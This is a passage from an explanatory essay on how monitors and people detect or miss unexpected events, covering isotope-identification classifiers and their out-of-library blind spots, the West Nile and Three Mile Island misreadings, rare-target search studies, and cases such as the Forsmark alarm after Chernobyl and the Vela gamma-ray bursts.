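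Marine Link also says that the monitors "now better detect radiological threats", but it reports no detection rate for any source, before or after. The claim is plausible for nuclear material, given PNNL's earlier findings about small sources, but harder to judge for something like the contaminated metal. The ports would still catch that metal if they kept a sensitive gross-count alarm alongside the energy rules. But if part of the 78% drop in alarms came from raising the gross-count threshold, they may now be less able to detect sources that the energy rules do not favour. Alarms would fall in both cases, so the alarm figures do not show which happened.

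### Isotope libraries

The hand-held instruments that officers use after an alarm count the gamma rays at each energy to produce an energy spectrum. A good spectrum has peaks that are almost a fingerprint of the isotope. An identifier compares the measured spectrum with a library of known isotopes. Some identifiers look up the energies of individual peaks, and others search for the mixture of library spectra that best reproduces the whole measurement.

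Human specialists also use libraries. The US Department of Energy keeps a team of spectroscopists on call around the clock, and Mukhopadhyay and Maurer describe one of its tools, PeakEasy, which has a library of 500 common radioisotopes and a database of about 30,000 gamma-ray energies. PeakEasy is designed not to identify isotopes automatically. The specialists identify them with the help of background measurements and sometimes photographs of the scene, and they can conclude that nothing in the library fits.

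Automated matching works differently. Suppose a detector has three energy channels and its library contains two isotopes. Isotope A gives 200, 100 and 0 counts in the three channels, and isotope B gives 0, 100 and 200. An isotope that is not in the library then produces 300 counts, all in the middle channel. The program finds the non-negative amounts of A and B that minimize the squared difference from the measurement. The best fit is half of A plus half of B, which gives 100 counts in every channel. The program therefore reports a mixture of 50% A and 50% B, although neither isotope is present and the fitted spectrum has counts in two channels where the detector recorded none.

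Real software can do the same. *GAMMA_FLOW* (Rädle, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program from two German government agencies that matches spectra in this way, using a library of the average spectrum of each known isotope. The paper warns that when the program reconstructs the spectrum of an unknown isotope, it may lose real features and add false peaks. The program normalizes the shares it reports to add up to 100%, so the list of isotopes looks complete whether or not an unknown isotope is present.

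The reconstruction can also help detect the problem, because a poor match suggests that something is missing from the library. Rädle and colleagues measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two spectra have the same shape and 0 when they have no channels in common. In the three-channel example, the similarity is only 0.58.

### Confidence on unfamiliar spectra

Many newer identifiers are neural networks trained on labelled spectra. A typical network calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each isotope on its list. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

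pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for isotope i, and the sum runs over every isotope on the list. The listed isotopes' probabilities therefore always add up to one, leaving none for an unlisted isotope. This is a closed-list classifier, which can output only categories fixed in advance.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If a network gives three isotopes logits of 8, 2 and 1, softmax assigns the first a probability of 99.7%. If another spectrum produces logits of −2, −8 and −9, the first isotope gets the same probability, because subtracting 10 from every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number. If low logits mean a poor match, the second spectrum matches none of the isotopes well, but the output looks the same as for a good match.

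The smoke monitor from the earlier example has the same problem. If it started by treating fire and normal air as equally likely and converted its score of −8 into a probability, it would report a 99.97% chance of normal air in the hot, smoke-free room. That probability would be correct if fire and normal air were the only possible explanations, but here both are wrong.

Training does not correct this. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct isotope, so it falls as that probability approaches one. Every training spectrum has a correct answer on the list, so training never penalizes the network for being confident when the correct answer is missing. *A Semi-Supervised Learning Method to Produce Explainable Radioisotope Proportion Estimates* (Van Omen and Morrow, 2024), a Sandia National Laboratories report,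 describes overconfidence as inherent to neural networks.

An unlisted isotope that resembles several listed ones equally may produce a spread of moderate probabilities instead of one high probability, and an operator could reject any spectrum whose highest probability is too low. But a faint or mixed spectrum from listed isotopes can produce the same spread, so this rule would reject some familiar sources. It would also accept unknown sources that happen to resemble a single listed isotope.

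*Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) describes PNNL classifiers trained for a detector that drives through a simulated city. The softmax output has 25 classes, one for background and 24 for types of source. Because this list is closed, a source of any other type is classified either as one of the 24, which raises an alarm under the wrong name, or as background, which raises no alarm. The misnamed alarm is the better outcome because somebody will probably investigate it.

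Their best network detected 43% of the sources and correctly identified 29.5%, with less than one false alarm an hour. Those figures are low partly because the dataset's creators made the sources faint, aiming for existing methods to detect about 50% of them at a stricter false-alarm rate. The figures cover only the listed types, so how the network would classify anything else is unknown.

### Rejecting spectra that do not fit

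"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the data a model was trained on. Spectroscopists use the term for two problems: a known isotope can look different because the detector or surroundings have changed, or the isotope may not have been in the training data.

In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained a network on simulated spectra, and it classified 75.4% of real test spectra correctly. They then adjusted it with unlabelled real spectra so that its internal features for real and simulated data had similar distributions, and accuracy rose to 90.4%. This is a large gain for isotopes already on the list, but the adjustment does not give the network a way to report an unlisted one. Aligning the features might even make an unlisted isotope look more like a listed one.

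Lalor and colleagues cite *Multilabel proportion prediction and out-of-distribution detection on gamma spectra*, by Van Omen, Morrow and colleagues, on the problem of new isotopes. That study covered 37 radioisotopes among the short-lived products of nuclear fission. The network estimated how much each isotope contributed to a spectrum, and the method could flag a spectrum as untrustworthy because it contained a new source or familiar sources in new proportions. The researchers trained the network on simulated data and applied it to PNNL measurements.

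Van Omen and Morrow tested a version of this method on a sodium iodide detector, which is cheaper and has poorer energy resolution. They trained a small network on 900,000 simulated spectra of mixtures of six isotopes, including americium-241 and cobalt-60. They trained it both to estimate each isotope's share and to reconstruct the measured spectrum from those shares and the six library spectra. They gave reconstruction a weight of 85% in the training objective, which kept reconstruction errors low without making the estimated shares much worse.

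A large reconstruction error then suggests that the library lacks something. A single threshold did not work well, because faint spectra have large errors even when every isotope in them is listed. Van Omen and Morrow therefore divided the simulated spectra of listed isotopes into 15 groups by signal strength and found the error that 99% of the spectra in each group stayed below. They used a smooth curve through those values as the threshold, with an expected false-alarm rate of 1%. They set it without unlisted isotopes, since in practice nobody knows which ones will turn up.

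The test used laboratory measurements of two isotopes missing from the library, caesium-137 and bismuth-207, along with measurements of four listed isotopes. Two million mixed spectra were generated from these measurements. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 50, the method flagged nearly all the spectra in which an unlisted isotope contributed more than half of the signal.

A ratio of 50 is a strong signal. The ratio is the source count divided by the square root of the background count. The simulated measurements lasted one minute and had about 18,000 background counts, so a ratio of 50 means about 6,700 source counts. At least half of these, about 3,350, came from the unlisted isotope. A gross-count alarm could detect a far weaker source, but it would not show whether the isotope was on the list.

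The method did worse with unlisted sources that resembled natural background, such as potassium-40 and thorium-232. It caught all of them only when the ratio was above 80 and they made up more than 70% of the signal. Van Omen and Morrow explain that background spectra are fairly similar to nearly all the spectra in the library, so a mixture of listed isotopes can resemble them. The method therefore rejects an unknown isotope most easily when its spectrum differs most from those in the library. Its weakness with background-like sources may also be a problem at ports, where naturally radioactive cargo is the most common cause of alarms.

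The two million test spectra came from only two unlisted isotopes, one detector and one room. With so many spectra, the estimated miss rates are precise for those isotopes, but they are little evidence of the miss rate for any other isotope.

Rädle and colleagues approached the threshold differently. They trained an example model on four isotopes and natural background, and it classified 94.8% of measured spectra correctly. All its errors confused an isotope with background. To imitate an unknown, they removed one isotope from the training data, retrained the model and gave it spectra of that isotope. They judged that any cosine-similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 would adequately separate known isotopes from unknown ones. This wide range suggests that the two groups were easy to tell apart in this example, but a future isotope could resemble the known isotopes more closely than the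 removed one did.

A strong background can also hide the mismatch. In the three-channel example, suppose the library includes a background spectrum of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 counts, and the unlisted isotope adds its 300 counts to the middle channel. The background spectrum alone has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the measured spectrum, so the best fit must score at least that well and would pass any threshold up to 0.9. But the extra counts put the middle channel almost seven standard deviations above its expected value. Checking parts of the spectrum separately might reveal them, and Van Omen and Morrow suggest reconstructing the spectrum region by region as a possible improvement to their method.

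They call the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs "absolutely crucial" for models that depend on simulated training data, and they recommend sending rejected spectra to a human spectroscopist. The extra check requires little computation, since their two models together took about ten minutes to train on an ordinary computer. *Module riid.models.neural_nets.lpe*, part of the documentation for Sandia's software package, nevertheless describes the check as optional. A user who skips it still gets a list of isotope shares for every spectrum.

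### West Nile virus in New York

Laboratories that identify viruses also compare samples with known candidates. In late August 1999, an infectious-disease specialist at a community hospital in Queens, New York, noticed an unusual number of patients with suspected inflammation of the brain or its surrounding membranes. Several also had a strange pattern of muscle weakness. Different doctors had seen the patients, so no one noticed the cluster until the specialist reviewed their cases. The specialist called the city health department, which brought in the state and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

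State and CDC laboratories tested blood and spinal fluid. On 3 September the CDC announced positive results for St. Louis encephalitis, according to *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress. St. Louis encephalitis was a sensible candidate because it was the most common cause of mosquito-borne outbreaks in the United States, although nobody had ever found it in New York City. The actual cause, West Nile virus, was known in Africa, western Asia, the Middle East and Europe but had never appeared in the Western Hemisphere.

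Both viruses are flaviviruses. Standard blood tests for these infections detect antibodies, and antibodies against one flavivirus often react with its relatives. A patient with West Nile virus can therefore test positive for St. Louis encephalitis if the laboratory does not also test for West Nile. The CDC did not begin testing samples against a wider variety of flaviviruses, to rule out a close relative, until later in September.

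Within about a week of the announcement, the state laboratory had results that appeared to conflict with the diagnosis, and its tests on human samples were still negative. Large numbers of birds were also dying. A veterinarian in Queens had treated birds with apparent nervous-system disorders by late June, and in August a state wildlife pathologist ruled out several common causes of death but did not find the actual cause. St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill the birds that carry it, so CDC officials regarded the bird deaths as a separate outbreak.

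The zoo veterinarians and the state pathologist turned to two federal animal-disease laboratories. By mid-September both had concluded that the birds had a virus, and that it did not appear to be St. Louis encephalitis or any other bird virus they had previously tested. Unlike a softmax classifier, which must choose among its known classes, the laboratories could report that nothing matched. Neither could identify the virus more precisely, and one sent its samples to the CDC for further analysis.

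The next clue was a mistaken report from a Connecticut agricultural laboratory that it had isolated St. Louis encephalitis virus from a dead bird and from mosquitoes near the outbreak area. The report connected the bird deaths with the human cases and implied that the virus was killing birds, which St. Louis encephalitis was not supposed to do. Its agreement with the CDC's diagnosis was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two laboratories can make the same mistake if both compare a new virus with the same familiar relative.

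Several people who had not made the original diagnosis helped correct it. On 15 September state officials invited a visiting academic researcher from California to try new methods on tissue from human patients. The head pathologist at the Bronx Zoo separately persuaded a US Army laboratory to examine the virus from the birds. Beginning on 23 September, the California researcher and the CDC each concluded that the virus was not St. Louis encephalitis and was new to the United States. In the week of 27 September the CDC confirmed that a "West Nile-like" virus had caused both outbreaks.

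Health officials eventually confirmed 62 human cases, including seven deaths. GAO concluded that the wrong diagnosis did not significantly affect whether the response was appropriate, since mosquitoes spread both viruses and the city had begun its mosquito control campaign on the day of the first announcement. Doctors had no effective antiviral drug for either disease. Investigating the human and animal cases separately may have done more harm than the wrong diagnosis. Animals were infected at least one to two months before the first human cases, so a diagnosis from the dead birds could have warned the city before anyone reached the hospital in Queens.

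## How people explain away readings they did not expect

In New York, a misleading test result led experts to the wrong diagnosis. People can also disregard an accurate reading because they don't believe it. On 28 March 1979, instruments at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania correctly recorded an explosion in the building around a damaged reactor. Most of the staff who saw the record blamed a faulty instrument or an electrical problem.

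### The stuck valve

At about 4 a.m. that day, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the station's second reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for well over two hours. NRC investigators later explained that the indicator on the control panel sensed the valve's electrical supply, not its position, so the panel showed a closed valve once the supply switched off.

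The pipe below the valve was too hot, which should have revealed the leak. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe usually ran at close to 200°F. Zewe also knew the relief valve had just opened, and he expected the pipe to take a while to cool.

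The operators' training misled them too. They had learned that a leak lowers both the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. This time the pressure fell but the level rose off the scale, because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. The operators concluded that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply and drained more out. The top of the reactor core eventually boiled dry, and the hot zirconium alloy around the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen.

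### Temperatures off the scale

At 5:41 a.m. the operators turned off the last of the pumps that circulated water through the core. Within half an hour, the temperature in one of the pipes leaving the reactor had passed 620°F, the top of the control-room scale. The pressure was then about 700 pounds per square inch (psi). Water at 620°F boils unless the pressure is at least 1,787 psi, so the pipe had to contain steam well above the boiling point of water at that pressure. The steam was that hot because it had passed over exposed fuel.

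Staff doubted the reading and checked it by connecting other instruments to the temperature sensors of the reactor's protection system. The instruments showed 700 to 800°F, and the staff accepted that the pipes were that hot. The NRC investigators concluded that people at the plant still did not understand what such hot steam meant.

Temperature sensors called thermocouples sat directly above the core. The plant computer printed question marks for many of them, because the sensors were damaged or their readings exceeded the computer's 700°F limit. Ivan Porter and four instrument technicians then measured some of them with test equipment. Porter gave the station manager, Gary Miller, five readings that ranged from below 100°F to above 2,000°F. Porter thought the sensors might be damaged, and Miller regarded the readings as unreliable.

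Some of the technicians suspected that the core was uncovered, but Porter did not pass this on to Miller. After Porter left, the technicians took a complete set of readings, which neither Miller nor the other senior staff knew about that day.

Porter suggested that the odd readings came from thermocouples that had melted and formed new junctions. This explanation was itself alarming, because the thermocouple materials melt at about 2,550°F. Miller had already concluded from the pipe temperatures that the core was hot, so he saw no further use for the thermocouple data. But he did not believe that the core had been uncovered, and the highest readings could have helped to change his mind.

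The staff had no training, experience or procedures for using these thermocouples, and the NRC investigators doubted that anyone with the same training should have worked out how badly the core was damaged. But they thought the superheated steam should have prompted the staff to look more closely at the other readings.

### The pressure spike

At 1:50 p.m. hydrogen from the core ignited, and the pressure in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, jumped from about 3 to 28 psi above normal air pressure and then fell below 4. Pumps automatically began spraying water into the building, two electrical supply lines cut out, and some people in the control room heard a thud.

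Michael Ross, an operations supervisor, saw the spike on the chart and blamed an instrument failure. Zewe could not imagine how a building of more than two million cubic feet could gain and lose pressure so quickly. Miller heard the thud, asked about it, and accepted the explanation that the ventilation system had changed modes. Operators began overriding the automatic safety signals within a minute and turned off the spray pumps after about six minutes.

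Instrument failure does not explain the spray pumps' behavior well. Six pressure switches controlled the pumps in two independent groups of three, and each group acted only when at least two of its switches tripped. For both groups to act by mistake, at least four switches would have had to fail at the same moment as the chart recorder. A shared electrical fault could have caused this, and the loss of two supply lines may have made such a fault seem more likely.

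A hydrogen burn seemed impossible because, according to the plant's safety analysis, hydrogen would take about four months after a loss of coolant to reach a flammable concentration. The President's Commission on the accident found that the licensing process had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and that the operating company and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not be significant for weeks. The leak through the relief valve led to enough hydrogen for a burn in under ten hours.

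The NRC investigators judged that the operators could not reasonably have been expected to think of hydrogen, but should have recognised that the pressure had really risen. Zewe rejected the reading because he could not explain it, though he could have accepted that the pressure had risen without knowing why.

The spike's significance was not generally known until late the following evening, more than 30 hours after the explosion. Early on Friday 30 March, Miller learned that the spike was real.

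Two shift supervisors, Joseph Chwastyk and Brian Mehler, later testified that they had believed the reading on the day. Chwastyk also said he had suspected a hydrogen explosion and told Miller, but in another interview he conceded that he might not have told him. The investigators concluded that neither man had explained his belief to his superiors. The witnesses testified months after the accident, during inquiries into what the company had known and reported, so they had reasons to be careful about what they admitted. The instrument records are better evidence that the spike was real. *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data* examined the pressure charts along with readings from 16 temperature detectors, steam-generator pressures and the printed log of the pressure switches.

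### A gorilla in a lung scan

Ross and Zewe noticed the spike and dismissed it, but experts can also look at something strange without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. Each radiologist read five scans of 100 to 500 images, with an average of ten nodules per scan. In the last scan, the experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

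Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report seeing the gorilla. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, adds that participants spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked directly at it. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 64% to 93%.

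The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, which may have affected whether people noticed the gorilla. The idea came from a 1999 experiment in which viewers counted basketball passes in a video while a gorilla walked through the game. The Medical Republic's *Actually, you probably would see that gorilla* reports that 67% of viewers counting passes by the team in black noticed the gorilla, compared with 8% of those watching the team in white. People looking for dark figures seem more likely to notice an unexpected dark figure. The article also describes a later version of the experiment in which the unexpected object's speed affected whether people noticed it.

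The 83% figure does not measure how often radiologists miss unexpected disease, because a gorilla in a lung is not a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to find abnormalities other than the one they were asked about, and may have specific ways of searching for them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five studies of inattentional blindness in radiology, some of which used clinically relevant findings such as a large breast mass.

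Eye tracking can help separate failures of attention from failures of judgement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a standard classification of radiologists' errors. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist examines the target at length but does not report it. Researchers have traditionally thought the three types are about equally common. Ross's mistake resembles a decision error, and a brighter display or a louder alarm would not have helped him.

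### Rare targets

People also miss things they have been told to look for if those things seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to search for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the displays did. When tools were rare, observers also decided much faster that a display contained none.

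This effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists then read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed a smaller share. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

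Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that observers who get used to answering "no" often press the button too soon, although they have seen the target. Observers who were allowed to correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Rarity may have the opposite effect in some tasks, because people sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target when clear examples become scarce. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback determines which effect occurs.

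The low-prevalence effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success with test displays that contained known targets and were spread through the session. But when people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind appeared in the test displays. This is discouraging for detecting unanticipated events, because nobody can insert examples of something they have not thought of.

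These experiments are most relevant to people who watch screens or scans for long periods. Someone reviewing an alarm already knows which reading to examine and usually has minutes or hours to seek more information, while a laboratory observer normally has one image and a few seconds. Observers in the rare-target studies also know what they are looking for. If they miss 30% of listed targets, they may well do worse with unlisted ones, but the experiments do not measure this. The experiments also do not test what happened with the pressure spike, when experienced people discussed a conspicuous reading and chose the wrong explanation.

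### Why dismissing an odd reading is usually right

Most strange readings have an ordinary cause. On the morning of the Three Mile Island accident, an air sample from Goldsboro, a town across the river from the plant, appeared to contain radioactive iodine. A state official mentioned the result at a press conference, but a more sensitive analysis later found no iodine. In the control room, operators had to deal with about 100 alarms in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the President's Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

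Investigating everything can also do harm. Many of the unexpected abnormalities that radiologists report turn out to need no treatment, and reporting them can lead to needless worry and medical care. The experts who first suspected a chemical explosion at Tokaimura were also relying on what had usually happened before.

The likelihood ratio from the worked example of the smoke monitor makes this argument more precise. If an event is present in a fraction p of cases, the rule that minimizes the expected cost of mistakes is to respond when

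p(reading | event) / p(reading | no event) > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the ratio has to exceed 1 when half of the cases are real, but 99 when only 1% are. Some of the extra misses in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment may therefore have occurred because participants sensibly demanded stronger evidence. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the required ratio at 1% falls to 1. A reviewer who has learned from thousands of harmless faults may have a good estimate of p and still dismiss too many readings, because those faults do not show how much harm a real event would do.

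### Telling a fault from an event

A second instrument can considerably change the odds that an unexpected reading is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such reading in 1,000 comes from a real event. An independent instrument responds to 90% of real events, but gives a matching false reading in only 1% of cases where the first instrument is faulty. If it responds, the odds of a real event rise ninety-fold, and the probability goes from 0.1% to about 8%. If a third independent instrument with the same error rates also responds, the probability rises to about 89%.

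Checking a reading against a second instrument works only if the two do not fail together. If a shared power supply makes the second instrument misread in half of the cases where the first one does, a matching reading raises the probability that the event is real to just 0.18%. A reviewer needs to know what the instruments have in common, including their sensors, cables, power and software. The reference instrument also has to be right. For example, a faulty ozone station at the South Pole made NASA's correct satellite data look wrong.

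Measuring a different physical quantity is often better than repeating the same measurement, because a single fault is less likely to make both readings fit the same explanation. At Three Mile Island, the pipe temperature was surprising on its own, but together with the pressure it showed that the pipe contained superheated steam. If a hydrogen explosion had raised the pressure in the building, the temperature should have risen too, whereas a broken pressure recorder would not have raised the temperature readings.

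Reviewers can apply the same test to the proposed fault. A broken chart recorder would explain a spike on paper but not why the spray pumps started. A ventilation damper might explain a thud but not the pressure record. Each person at Three Mile Island could find a harmless cause for the part they knew about, and Miller accepted the ventilation explanation without knowing about the spike. He might have doubted it if someone had told him about the thud, the chart and the pumps together.

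A second reviewer can help if they see the original readings before hearing the first reviewer's explanation. John Flint, an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer, examined the plant's instruments that morning and found that the neutron count outside the core had been strange. He suggested that more neutrons had been escaping because steam had replaced some of the water, and he concluded that the core had been uncovered earlier. He told several people, including George Kunder, the head of technical support, but by then the count had settled and Kunder no longer considered it a priority.

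## Unexpected events that monitors caught anyway

Flint's observation changed little at Three Mile Island that day, but people elsewhere have traced odd readings to causes that nobody had planned for. In 1984 a road monitor in New Mexico led investigators to a broken radiotherapy machine in Mexico, and in 1986 a routine check on power-station workers in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident. Such cases suggest what helps a monitor catch unexpected events, but they are a biased sample because events that no monitor registers usually leave nothing to write about.

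### A wrong turn at Los Alamos

On 16 January 1984 a truck delivering steel bars for reinforcing concrete took a wrong turn at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and set off a radiation monitor on the road. The laboratory had presumably installed the monitor to detect its own radioactive material, but the steel in the truck contained cobalt-60, an isotope used in radiotherapy.

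A camera photographed the truck automatically, and investigators identified its owner as a steel company in Albuquerque. By 18 January, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident*, state officials had traced the bars through a dealer in Phoenix to a foundry in Chihuahua, Mexico. They also learned of another shipment, on five trucks, at the El Paso border crossing. US Customs held the trucks, and Texas inspectors found that their steel was radioactive too.

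The only radioactive isotope in the bars was cobalt-60, which pointed to a commercial sealed source. Investigators first suspected an industrial gauge because of an earlier incident at an American mill, but Mexican authorities traced the cobalt to a radiotherapy machine that a clinic in Juárez had bought second-hand in 1977 and never used. In late 1983 a clinic electrician and others took the machine away in a pickup truck. Somebody broke open its capsule, which held about 6,000 cobalt pellets a millimetre across. The group sold the parts to a scrapyard for $10, according to *Contaminated Rebar from Juarez*, a page from the American university consortium ORAU. A magnetic crane scattered the pellets through the scrap, and foundries melted them together.

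On 24 January investigators found the second of the two foundries that had supplied the United States, and on 26 January they found the pickup, according to the regulator's day-by-day chronology. This is more credible than ORAU's claim that they found both foundries, the scrapyard and the pickup within three days of the alarm. The pickup had stood in a residential street for weeks with pellets in the back. A person standing a metre away at the worst spot would have exceeded the American annual radiation limit for the public in under a minute. The alarm in New Mexico may therefore have mattered most to people in Juárez.

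Contaminated steel had been entering the United States for five weeks, since about 10 December, before anyone noticed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that 500 to 931 tons of contaminated bars crossed the border. It thought 500 more likely because brokers and their customers had often both reported the same steel.

The second foundry, owned by Falcon Products of St. Louis, made cast-iron table bases, mostly for restaurants. Falcon believed that few of them had reached customers. On 30 January an Illinois state trooper, whose patrol car carried a radiation detector, stopped a truck full of contaminated bases on a toll road. Investigators already knew about Falcon's castings, but this detection was an early sign that the castings had spread further than the company thought. Falcon had shipped about 33,000 castings to 1,400 customers. Inspectors found about 2,500 contaminated ones,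 in 40 states.

The regulator noted that it was lucky the radiation came from cobalt-60, because its gamma rays are detectable at a distance and gamma detectors are the most common radiation instruments. Alpha or low-energy beta radiation would have been much harder to find. An energy rule tuned to weapons material at a port might have excluded cobalt-60's gamma rays because their energies are high.

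### Contaminated shoes at Forsmark

On the morning of 28 April 1986, workers arriving at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, about 150 km north of Stockholm, set off the radiation alarm at the entrance because they had radioactivity on their shoes. The plant had gates to measure gamma radiation on employees going in and out, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, from Sweden's geological survey (SGU). Kyiv Post's *The discovery* reports that rain had fallen on parts of Sweden the day before, with the wind from the south-east.

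The alarm sounded for one person after another, according to Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*, so one careless worker could not have been the cause. Although these people were on their way in, the plant's staff assumed that their own reactors were leaking. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) reports that the staff also found radioactivity on cars, on the ground and in puddles, but no technical sign of an accident at the plant. They still acted as though there had been one and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

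Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the Forsmark staff started with the wrong explanation. But they accepted that the radioactivity was real before they could account for it, and their first explanation led them to take more measurements. Cliff Robinson, an engineer who had set off the alarm, tested himself again and found radioactive particles that the plant did not normally produce. He told Reuters that he at first feared somebody had exploded a nuclear bomb (quoted in TheJournal.ie, 2016). Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that measurements by the Swedish defence research institute soon ruled out a weapons test. High readings along the whole east coast showed that Forsmark was not the source.

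The fallout from Chernobyl had reached the Nordic countries late on 27 April, so the gates at Forsmark responded within about half a day. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Contamination and Radiation Exposure, Evaluation and Measures in the Nordic Countries* (1996) says that all the world knew of the accident by noon on the 28th, two and a half days after it began. That is probably too early, since an analysis that Forsmark had ordered did not point to a reactor until about six that evening. By then, Finland and other places in Sweden were also measuring raised radiation levels, so without the gates somebody else would probably have raised the alarm within hours or a day.

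### Gamma-ray bursts

The scientists who ran the detectors on America's Vela satellites took much longer to understand what they had recorded. The US Air Force launched the first pair in October 1963, soon after a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. Bonnell and Klebesadel (1996), in *A brief history of the discovery of cosmic gamma-ray bursts*, explain that a bomb exploding in space would be detected by its flash of X-rays and confirmed by its gamma rays and neutrons. A country might hide the flash behind a thick shield or the far side of the Moon, so the designers built the gamma-ray detectors to pick up delayed radiation from the expanding cloud of debris. By coincidence, this also allowed the detectors to record gamma-ray bursts, brief floods of gamma rays from far outside the solar system that nobody then knew existed.

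At test-ban talks in 1959, the physicist Stirling Colgate asked whether a supernova, an exploding star, would set off a false alarm on the proposed satellites. Eckhardt recounts in *The Weapons-Test Connection* that scientists at Los Alamos later searched the early Vela data for signs of one, but they looked only around the times of reported supernovae and found nothing. The search could succeed only if the gamma rays came from a kind of event that astronomers already knew about.

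The detectors on the third and fourth pairs of satellites recorded data automatically whenever the count rose. The designers chose this method because the memory was too small to keep everything between transmissions, but it also meant that nobody had to decide in advance when to record. The method produced many false triggers. Ray Klebesadel, who was responsible for the X-ray and gamma-ray instruments at Los Alamos, kept files of events that had triggered a detector but were clearly not nuclear explosions.

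He began to suspect that some events had reached more than one satellite. A manual search of about 15 months of data found 73 events on one satellite and about 100 on its twin, of which eight had occurred on both within ten seconds of each other. If the events had been independent and spread evenly over those 40 million seconds or so, the expected number of such matches would have been

73 × 100 × 20 / 40,000,000 ≈ 0.004.

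(The 20 seconds allow for either satellite to record an event up to ten seconds before the other.) Most of the matches therefore had to have a common cause, and five coincided with solar flares. Of the remaining three, two were weak and one was strong. The strong one, from 2 July 1967, was about 100 times the background and had the same double peak on both satellites. An older pair of satellites also recorded it.

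Klebesadel and Roy Olson found this evidence in the stored data in 1969, according to Klebesadel's own account with Bonnell. Grant (2020), in *The Mystery Flash that Changed Astrophysics*, says Klebesadel saw it in 1967, but that is the year of the burst. Klebesadel and Olson did not publish the evidence when they found it. As late as June 1970, the Los Alamos scientists thought cosmic rays or the Sun might still explain a single event, and they worried that no telescope had seen anything at the same time.

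The next satellites had clocks good enough to give a direction. Gamma rays take about 0.83 seconds to cross the satellites' orbit, which was 250,000 km wide, and the new instruments could time the start of an event to about 0.2 seconds. If two satellites are a distance D apart and the burst arrives at an angle θ to the line between them, the delay between their readings is

Δt = (D/c) cos θ,

where c is the speed of light. A delay of 0.4 seconds across the full orbit gives an angle of about 61 degrees. One pair of satellites narrows the source to a ring on the sky, and further pairs reduce the ring to one or two points. These directions ruled out the Earth and the Sun. In 1973 Klebesadel, Olson and Ian Strong announced 16 bursts recorded between July 1969 and July 1972.

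Some astronomers suspected that military secrecy had caused the delay. Eckhardt attributes it to surprise, and Bonnell and Klebesadel say that neither the data nor the discovery was ever classified. Eckhardt was writing in Los Alamos's own magazine, and the lab had an interest in that explanation. But the false triggers and the missing telescope sightings were real obstacles. Tom Cline at NASA also had strange signals, from a detector meant for solar flares, and he too published only after the Vela team did.

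### Ruthenium over Europe

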